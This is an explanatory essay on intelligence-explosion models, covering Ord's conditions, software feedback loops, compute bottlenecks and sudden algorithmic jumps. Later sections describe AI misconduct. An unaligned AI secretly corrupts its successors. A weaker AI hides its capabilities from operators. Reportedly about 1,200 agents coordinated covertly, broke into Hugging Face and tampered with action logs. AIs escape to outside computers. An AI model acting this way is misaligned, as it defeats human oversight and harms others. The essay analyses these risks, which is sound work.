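A(t) is singular if and only if ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to +∞

Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if infinitely many trips round the loop fit into a finite period and the improvements from those trips add up to infinity. If the first condition fails, only finitely many improvements can happen by any date. If the improvements add up to a finite total, A stays below some ceiling, even after infinitely many of them. If both conditions hold, A passes every finite level before the period is over.

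Ord names the first condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose runner has to cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances. Generation times must shrink fast enough that their total stays finite, and shrinking towards zero does not guarantee this. If the nth generation of AI works n times as fast as the first, the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the total grows without limit. If it works n² times as fast, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the total never exceeds 1.65. The roboticist Hans Moravec found this difference in an earlier model of AI-driven chip progress.

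The two conditions can't compensate for each other. Ord imagines a loop that multiplies A by 2^A every round, with generation times that shrink as 1/n. Despite its enormous gains, it never becomes singular. A second loop adds only 1/n to A on the nth round, but it does become singular because its generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

A minimum generation time rules out singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. If each trip round the loop takes at least three months, at most forty trips fit into ten years. Ord concludes that explosive growth in stepped models normally never reaches infinity.

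### Solomonoff's example

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described the simplest case of a shrinking generation time in 1985. Human engineers had been doubling computing speeds at regular intervals. If AIs take over that work and the first doubling takes two years, they then run on computers that are twice as fast, so they do the same amount of research in one year. The next doubling takes half a year, the one after that a quarter, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

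Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because nobody can build and install new machines any faster. The first four doublings go as before and end after three years and nine months, and every later doubling takes three months. At year 4, when the original version reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. They are 512 times as fast at year 5 and 8,192 times as fast at year 6. Speed is then growing sixteenfold a year, which is exponential growth and never reaches infinity in a finite time.

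The floor prevents infinite growth but leaves most of the danger, because one project could still pull far ahead of its rivals. When computer speeds doubled every two years, a project six months ahead of its rival had computers about 19 percent faster. If speeds grow sixteenfold a year, the same lead makes them four times as fast.

Solomonoff's model makes the loop look easier than it is. It assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but chip-makers have needed more researchers and capital for each successive doubling, and new manufacturing methods have had long lead times.

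### How short a generation can become

Generation times range from seconds to decades. In Ord's examples, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, developing better methods for the main training run takes months, and an AI can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects it to tools and organises its work. But the quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI that kept rewriting its scaffold but not its underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements.

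Training time is the most obvious limit on how fast the loop can run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a typical training run for a leading model at three months. It concludes that this delay would not stop progress from accelerating, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. On its middle estimates, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, or six times when retraining is included. Developers use the extra doubling to train an equally good model on half the computing power in half the time, rather than to train a smarter one.

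Training time slows the feedback loop more if full automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's spreadsheet models, AI capabilities reach infinity after about 5 months if improvements take effect immediately, about 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and about 16 months if it lasts 100 days.

This result and Ord's argument conflict less than they seem to. Forethought's model lets training runs keep getting shorter indefinitely, provided that developers can spread each run across enough chips, but Forethought does not expect capabilities to become literally infinite. Ord accepts that a loop could shorten its own generation time by a large factor, but argues that it must eventually reach some minimum. Forethought's reasoning is therefore about how the acceleration could start, while Ord's is about how it would end.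 Neither can say how long the minimum generation time is. Anyone hoping to inspect each new model before it built the next would have far less time if the minimum were a day than if it were three months.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord combines these ideas to describe a plausible course for an intelligence explosion, assuming each cycle of the feedback loop improves AI by the same proportion.

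- In phase 0, people do all the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more and more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate keeps rising, so progress is faster than exponential.
- In phase 2, the generation time has reached its floor. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
- In phase 3, AI approaches a ceiling, and progress levels off.

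A feedback loop could stall far below the greatest possible intelligence. It could be held back by the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or by some weakness in the AI that began the process. Two intelligence explosions might therefore stop at different levels.

Only phase 1 resembles the runaway process in Good's argument, and it is temporary. But FOOM does not require infinite growth. If phase 1 lasts a few weeks and phase 2 begins far above human ability, the outcome is the one Yudkowsky predicted. Ord points out that even a constant speed-up, with no explosion, could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

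### Why a curve cannot settle the matter

Ord shows that a rising growth rate in AI ability doesn't establish that ability will become infinite at a definite date. Suppose a measure of ability, A, grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Under the equation dA/dt = kA^r, a rising growth rate means that r is above 1, and so that A becomes infinite at a definite date. But the same data also fit a growth rate that keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. In that case A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but always finite. Whether A ever becomes infinite depends on the entire future course of the loop, and a finite stretch of data covers only part of it, so slow growth could later become explosive and rapid acceleration could fade.

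An elasticity above one is still some evidence that an explosion is coming, though Ord considers it limited. He recommends also watching how the elasticity changes and how quickly and far generation times can fall. His policy suggestions include requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

Whether AI progress counts as faster than exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the usual scale of playing strength, but the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Singular growth depends less on the scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Even so, some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long they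 take people. An infinite score would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, but an AI could achieve it while still lacking creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use. Each improvement in AI makes later research more productive, but it also uses up an opportunity and leaves harder ones behind. The reproduction number is the first effect divided by the second. If it is above 1, a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. In the simple research equation this number is λ/β, so the threshold is the familiar λ/β = 1.

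Burtsev's main addition is that a longer development cycle limits how fast an improvement can amplify, though it doesn't move the threshold. The maximum rate is ln(R)/τ, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the length of the cycle. With R = 1.25 and a half-year cycle, a small advantage needs at least 19 months to double, however many researchers and chips the developer adds. Halving the cycle length halves that time. A loop that has just passed the threshold may therefore look like ordinary progress for years.

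Feedback can speed up AI progress by years even if the loop stalls or never becomes self-sustaining. In one of Burtsev's simulations, whose numbers are illustrative and not forecasts, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In another, the reproduction number rises modestly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches human level, because the remaining problems have become too hard. AI still reaches that level after about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback.

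## A software loop inside one laboratory

Researchers have tried hardest to measure the loop in which AI takes over a single company's research and improves AI software on chips the company already owns. This loop is the closest modern equivalent of FOOM. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined a program that rewrote its own code, while most people who now worry about a fast takeoff imagine something closer to a research department, in which copies of an AI keep training better models to replace themselves.

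Forethought calls the outcome a software intelligence explosion. Software here means everything except the hardware, including the design of the neural network, the training method, the data and the scaffold around the model. Forethought holds the number of chips constant to find out whether software improvements alone could cause an explosion. It focuses on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while factories need time to make new chips. Real companies would keep buying chips, which would make an explosion more likely than the analysis implies.

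### How the loop would run

The process has five steps.

1. A company builds an AI that can replace any researcher or engineer who could do the job remotely.
2. It runs as many copies as its chips allow.
3. The copies propose changes to the software, try them out in experiments and keep whatever works.
4. Some of these changes make AI cheaper to run, so the same chips can hold more copies. Others make training more efficient, so the company can train a more capable model with the computing power it has.
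5. The company puts the improved AI to work on the next round of research.

Each improvement in this sequence can be an ordinary one, like those laboratories already make. The speed comes from making so many of them, so the sequence doesn't require a sudden jump in ability.

The second step could produce an enormous workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate its size from the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a company can generate. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would provide the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by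 up to a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands.

The estimate assumes that an expert AI costs no more to run than today's models, and that research gets all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. Companies might be willing to divert much of that capacity from customers to research. One of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) argued that $100,000 of computing power might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

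A workforce of millions would speed up research even if the loop stopped there. Progress would keep accelerating only if the return to research were above 1.

### What a doubling of research effort buys

Estimates of the return start from how fast AI software has been improving. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. The cost of running a language model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain some of the decline. Forethought settled on a halving time of about six months for both training and running. It compared this pace with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that the return is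 probably above 1.

In a later Forethought paper, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate the return at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ, the crowding parameter, is 0.5, a return of 0.4 makes each doubling of efficiency take 68 percent longer than the one before, so the loop soon fizzles, while a return of 3.6 makes each doubling take about 22 percent less time. How far an explosion could go is even less certain. They estimated the limits of software by asking various people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors called the resulting figures "especially speculative" and agreed that a wider range would be fair, which would put more weight on very dramatic explosions.

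Chan and colleagues build a timetable from newer estimates, which put the return at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Averaging the underlying parameters gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, about the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as today.

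The same equation fits infinitely many doublings into 19 months, so everything beyond the tenfold speed-up happens in the last two months. A real company would reach its minimum generation time well before the end, but the timetable still suggests that a loop of this kind could look manageable for more than a year.

λ is a little odd because it is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Jones's model rules this out. If λ is 1 and the return stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which isn't very different. Uncertainty about the return matters much more, since the 90 percent ranges for two of the three areas include values below 1.

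The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years in which companies were adding chips very quickly, and some software improvements need a lot of computing power to make much difference. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may therefore have come from the added chips. Chan and colleagues also list errors that could make the estimates too low, such as leaving out improvements that developers make after the main training run. But the problem with chips seems the most serious, because the scenario holds the number of chips fixed.

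### More copies or better ones

These calculations assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard equation implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implication implausible.

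Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per chip. People do the remaining tasks, which limits total research output. Under Tadepalli's estimate of how hard it is to make up for one task with another, an AI that can do half of the tasks can raise output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited copies. If it can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370-fold. Automating more tasks raises the limit, but if a company doesn't also make its AI more efficient, it only spreads the same copies over more work.

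An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. In this model people always keep some of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate if their share shrinks quickly enough.

Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress, and each must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. The capability estimate is 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), based on the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The efficiency estimate is only 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). Both are highly uncertain, and when Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49 percent produced an explosion.

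The model leaves out the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so that 49 percent shouldn't be read as the probability of an explosion. The weakness on the efficiency side is a firmer result, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, so a laboratory that released good figures on this could settle more of the argument than any further modelling.

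### Fifteen percent and nine percent

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

Their calculation multiplies three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because AI efficiency and the resources that go into research have both been roughly tripling every year. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, which they take from past models, whose scores rise by about 4.5 points whenever effective compute doubles. The third is the effect of capability on research effort. For the loop to keep its pace, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, so each point must raise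 it by roughly 15 percent.

Nobody has measured the remaining number, the extra research effort that each point brings, but Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

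The true figure for that period is probably below 9 percent. The paper calls the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers don't raise total research effort in proportion, because research also needs computing power. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the authors expect the effect of each point to keep growing.

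The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate, because it assumes that efficiency triples every year, which is one of several assumptions in the literature. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one 2026 estimate suggests, and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the loop has already passed it. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

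Chan and colleagues cite this calculation and accept that AI has not yet made research productive enough for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. That seems reasonable, though the evidence is one company's survey and a benchmark index. Forecasters were more cautious in August 2025, before most of the recent gains. Experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 8 percent.

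### Can more thought replace more experiments?

A researcher with a new idea for training AI usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of AIs doing research would have to share them, and most might have to wait to run experiments. They could use that time to think harder, and so choose better experiments or learn more from each one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between thought and computing power, or how well one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more thinking can keep making up for a lack of chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips caps how much research can be done, however many AIs are thinking. The loop could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved, and in that case human researchers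 could have set off an explosion without AI's help.

Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from what companies bought. Between 2014 and 2024, researchers became much more expensive relative to computing power. A company that can easily replace one with the other should shift heavily towards computing power in response. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which is easily high enough to allow an explosion.

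They then assumed instead that researchers learn little from small experiments and need ones close in size to the latest models. Those models have grown so much that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

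Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company can run has never changed. The one-third figure also seems inconsistent with an Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute that year and final training runs only 10 percent.

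The main reply to the bottleneck is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, which Forethought points out has happened throughout the history of AI. But this doesn't remove the bottleneck in the second version of the model, where an algorithm that makes experiments twice as efficient also makes the main training run twice as efficient. The company uses the gain to train a stronger AI, and can run no more experiments at that larger scale than it could at the old one.

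A better reply is that researchers can learn to get more out of small experiments. If they can predict how a method will work in a full training run from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand useful tests instead of one. Chan and colleagues note that people already extrapolate from very small scales. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant, but AI researchers might keep improving it, which would ease the bottleneck without new chips.

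How far a software loop can go depends on how much of AI progress shows up in small tests. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the case where little of it does with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising the quality of the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further has no effect until the company gets more chips, no matter how many AI researchers work on the algorithms.

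### What researchers expect to hold it back

Computing power was also the limit raised most often in the interviews Field and colleagues conducted in August and September 2025. Researchers raised it in 11 of the 25 conversations and mentioned data in 5. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad, since an AI can generate as many ideas as anyone wants.

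Evidence from 2026 partly contradicts that expectation. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. AI seems to be improving at judgement while still failing at parts of the execution. However, choosing a sensible next step is a much smaller achievement than inventing a new approach. One PhD student in the interviews doubted that language models could invent one, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance.

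Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could stop an explosion: hard-to-automate tasks, diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, and processes that take a long time however many researchers there are. They find only indirect evidence about the hard-to-automate tasks. Economic models suggest that fast enough automation elsewhere could overcome them, as in Tadepalli's model, but nobody has measured which tasks will resist automation or how much they matter. Chan and colleagues also have no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs, though developers might avoid the delay by improving one model repeatedly after its main training.

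Data could limit the loop more in some fields than in others. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have turned to tasks that a computer can check, so that a model learns from its own attempts. Much of AI research suits this method, because an AI can change some code and quickly see whether the result runs faster or scores better. Biology often does not, because checking an answer requires a slow and expensive experiment. Ord concludes that even an AI with unlimited effective compute might not surpass people at everything, since its performance could level off wherever no clear measure of success exists. A software explosion could then produce an AI that is exceptional at programming and mathematics but has fairly ordinary political judgement.

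In the interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had repeatedly seen objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and several people noted that believers tend to leave universities for companies. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But Field and colleagues had invited 182 researchers, and those who agreed to an hour-long interview about intelligence explosions were probably not typical.

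### Larger jumps, a wider lead and corrupted successors

If the loop does accelerate, powerful AI would arrive sooner, and Ord also expects larger jumps in capability from one release to the next. Suppose a company releases a new model every four months. At ten times the present pace, each release would contain more than three years of progress by today's standards, and nobody outside the company would see the models in between.

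The leader's advantage also widens, as it did in Solomonoff's example. At ten times today's pace, a rival three months behind would lack progress that now takes two and a half years, even if it went through exactly the same acceleration three months later. The gap could close if the leader reached a ceiling, and sooner if the rival stole the leader's model. Even a temporary gap might matter, though. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresaw this might threaten or attack first. They add that better AI could also strengthen the defence, and that the spread of technology might preserve the balance.

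An automated laboratory would also give an unaligned AI many opportunities to corrupt its successors, the other danger on Ord's list. The AI would be writing the training code, producing much of the data and perhaps grading the new model's behaviour, so it could try to give its successor the goals it wanted. Its makers would probably be watching less closely than before. Chan and colleagues point out that people who are less involved in research lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them.

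An AI trying to pass on its goals to a new model would have its own alignment problem, because it would need to do so reliably and without anyone noticing. If nobody knows how to control a new model's goals, the AI may not be able to either, at least at first. This difficulty gives less protection as the AI gets better at research, and it protects only against deliberate corruption. An AI with slightly wrong goals could still pass on its flaws by accident, through the data it generates.

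### One lineage of AIs

The threshold for a software explosion may be hard to see, because the loop can become self-sustaining without anyone taking a distinct step to start it. One company researcher in the interviews complained that people talk as though self-improvement will suddenly start working one day, when it is already under way and "much more gradual". But if the estimates above are roughly right, a self-sustaining loop could lead to a dangerous AI within months.

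Whether one AI system or several cross into the dangerous range depends mostly on how far ahead the leading company is. If one company pulls away, the first AI able to take over will descend from the systems that did that company's research. Carlsmith would count the company's whole AI workforce as a single agent if the copies share a goal and pass it on to their successors. The copies might well act together even if the company tries to keep them apart. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. If two or three companies instead run the same loop within weeks of one another, and none gets far ahead, several AI lineages will approach the ability to take over at about the same time.

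Early in the process, the company could still reverse a failure by stopping the copies and going back to an older model. Later it might not be able to, if AIs had escaped to computers it doesn't control. The AIs would still have to extend their influence beyond the data centre to the physical world, where experiments and supply chains take time, and Chan and colleagues accept that AIs might become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before they were superhuman at everything. A corrupted successor may be the hardest failure to reverse, because nobody would know it was corrupted.

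How well lessons from earlier AIs carry over depends on whether efficiency or capability drives the loop. If most of the gains come from efficiency, the company ends up with many more copies of an AI that people have had some chance to study, though a million copies can do things that one cannot. If the gains come from capability, each generation is less like the ones people tested, and other AIs do more of the testing. Tadepalli's result that an explosion needs both suggests that nobody should count on the easier case, in which most of the gains come from efficiency.

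A software loop would probably give more warning than Yudkowsky's FOOM, which would take weeks or hours. In Chan and colleagues' timetable, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But most of the acceleration comes near the end, and it would happen inside a company. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Rules triggered by large chip purchases, or by training runs above a certain size, would not detect an intelligence explosion that needed neither.

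## A sudden jump that needs no feedback loop

AI could become dangerous in one step, rather than through a software loop's long series of improvements, each made with help from the last. Somebody might find a much better way to build AI, try it on existing computers, and get a system far beyond any before it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats such "paradigm shifts" as a path to superintelligence separate from recursive improvement. The new AI might go on to start a software loop, but it could already be dangerous by then.

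### Humans and other apes

The main precedent is human evolution. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that humans pulled ahead of other apes without redesigning their own brains. In *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), he notes that natural selection shaped early human brains for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans. Those brains later proved able to build nuclear power plants, which takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy that no ancestor had needed. Evolution probably added few genes to get there, so a small change to a mind can apparently produce many new abilities at once. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of humans' impact on their environment.

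Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that a chimp's success depends little on the abilities that make humans powerful. Evolution could therefore go millions of years without making simple changes that would have made chimps much better at science. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so he expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly.

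*Continuing the takeoffs debate* finds this plausible but far from conclusive, because people overlook things too. For example, AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. The essay also explains how a small gain in one skill could produce a large gain in another. If each learner copies a technique correctly 90 percent of the time, the technique passes through about ten learners before someone miscopies it. At 95 percent it passes through about twenty, so a species that copies slightly better can build up culture much faster.

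Yudkowsky replies that Christiano shows only that AI might develop differently from human intelligence, not that it will develop smoothly. That seems right, but a single case from evolution can't show how large a gap AI developers would leave unexplored. Some of the human advantage may also come from the one-time gain of being able to accumulate knowledge, rather than from better individual brains. In his 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, which he outlined in *New report*, Yudkowsky tries to separate the two. AI systems that learn from human writing already have much of the advantage of accumulated knowledge, which probably leaves less for a new design to add.

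### A brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes how such a jump might happen in modern AI. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, believes that language models will never reach superintelligence but that a different learning algorithm will. He takes the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as proof that such an algorithm exists. He regards the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, as more or less one general-purpose learning algorithm. The whole brain's design is simple enough to fit in the human genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, but researchers are trying to find out.

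Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI of this kind from scratch. He thinks that once the method produced anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes estimates that the step would take two years or less of calendar time, and thinks it might happen within a single training run.

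Byrnes expects so little work because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human text, which quickly gives them many human abilities but makes it unclear how they could go much further. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting it to human level would be hard, but the same learning process could then take it well past that level. Until near the end, language models would do almost everything better, so hardly anyone would use the new AI or worry about it. Its developers might still be testing it when it became superintelligent. It could improve itself after that, but he thinks most of the jump would already have happened and self-improvement would only speed up the rest.

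Byrnes bases his estimate of one graphics card on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. His premise that language models would remain research tools, comparable to search engines and programming software, also looks weaker than it did in 2025. Since then, as Genewein and colleagues report, AI has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It has also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A much better algorithm may still exist, but it would probably arrive in a world with far more capable AI than Byrnes assumed, and that AI might discover it. Byrnes replies that he isn't sure this would matter, because the dangerous period begins after the discovery, whoever makes it.

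### Hardware overhang

A new method would cause a larger jump if there were a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power already in place than current methods can use well. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes it as a situation in which, once the software for powerful AI exists, people can quickly divert existing machines to running many copies of it. *Taboo compute overhang* warns that people use the term in several senses, including how quickly developers could scale up their largest training runs.

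The overhang would be enormous on Byrnes's estimates. If a human-level AI needs one graphics card to run, a team that trains such an AI and then rents 10,000 cards can run 10,000 copies. Byrnes thinks the world may already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies. The overhang could be large even if training took a whole data centre. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that the chips used for training can then run many copies.

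Extra hardware can also make an algorithmic innovation more effective. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. According to MIT FutureTech's summary, most of the remainder came from innovations that help more as computing power increases, such as the transformer.

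In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), Byrnes imagines that the transformer's advantage over older networks is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale. Companies would have gained that extra factor of ten gradually, as they bought more chips. If nobody had found the transformer until 2025, a company could have gained all of it at once. A similar idea that researchers have so far missed could bring a larger jump than the transformer did.

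### Would a weaker version come first?

Christiano argues that before any sudden jump, slightly weaker AIs would already have transformed the world. He makes the same objection to the nanotechnology scenario. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be earlier versions but doubts that they will matter much. He gives the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which was almost able to do so an hour earlier but was not nearly as useful then. He also asks which earlier cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, implying that there was none.

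A weaker AI might also have reasons to hide what it can do. Yudkowsky imagines one that can conceal 95 percent of what its actions mean from its operators. It does nothing suspicious because it would get caught. A slightly better AI that can conceal everything takes the actions the weaker one avoided, so a small gain in ability completely changes how the AI behaves.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, makes a more specific objection to Byrnes in the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that the first version of a brain-like algorithm would be inefficient, so it would need a large cluster of chips before anyone could make it work on a single chip. Developers would also combine it with language models to get results sooner. He therefore expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence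 on a graphics card. He notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best player would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

Byrnes replies that weaker versions won't be noticed, because language models will outperform them at everything they can do. He also doubts that imitation would help. A person who hears an unfamiliar remark asks what it means, and he thinks that making her repeat it automatically would hinder her learning. Greenblatt answers that developers could use human data in some other way. Another commenter argues that evolution found the brain's design step by step, so each part must have been useful by itself. But people copying the finished brain need not follow evolution's order, and like someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece, they may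 have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

Greenblatt's objection is strong against the one-card scenario but doesn't rule out a sudden jump. A year of weaker versions inside one company would give the company some warning and everybody else very little. How long that period would last depends on how much fine-tuning a new method needs. In a 2026 essay, Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have made training only about ten times as efficient since 2018. He takes this as a sign that researchers get most of the benefit of a new method quickly. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of AI's efficiency gains to many small changes, which would fit slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support Byrnes on this point, but he calls the history of language models weak evidence for how a different kind of AI would develop.

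Scaling up a new method could also take time. Scott Alexander notes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time building bigger systems. Those systems now exist, so a laboratory willing to bet on a new method could use them to scale up much faster. Alexander still expects steady progress rather than a jump. He thinks laboratories will look for a new method only when language models stop improving, and that progress will then resume at about the old rate.

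### How often technology has jumped

The research group AI Impacts studied how often technologies improve abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020) expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record that had been rising by two units a year rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. The investigation calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

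*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress across 38 trends, which came from 63 events. Only ten of those events produced a jump that was both large and robust. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Twelve trends, or 32 percent, had at least one such jump. These jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year but accounted for about 14 percent of all progress.

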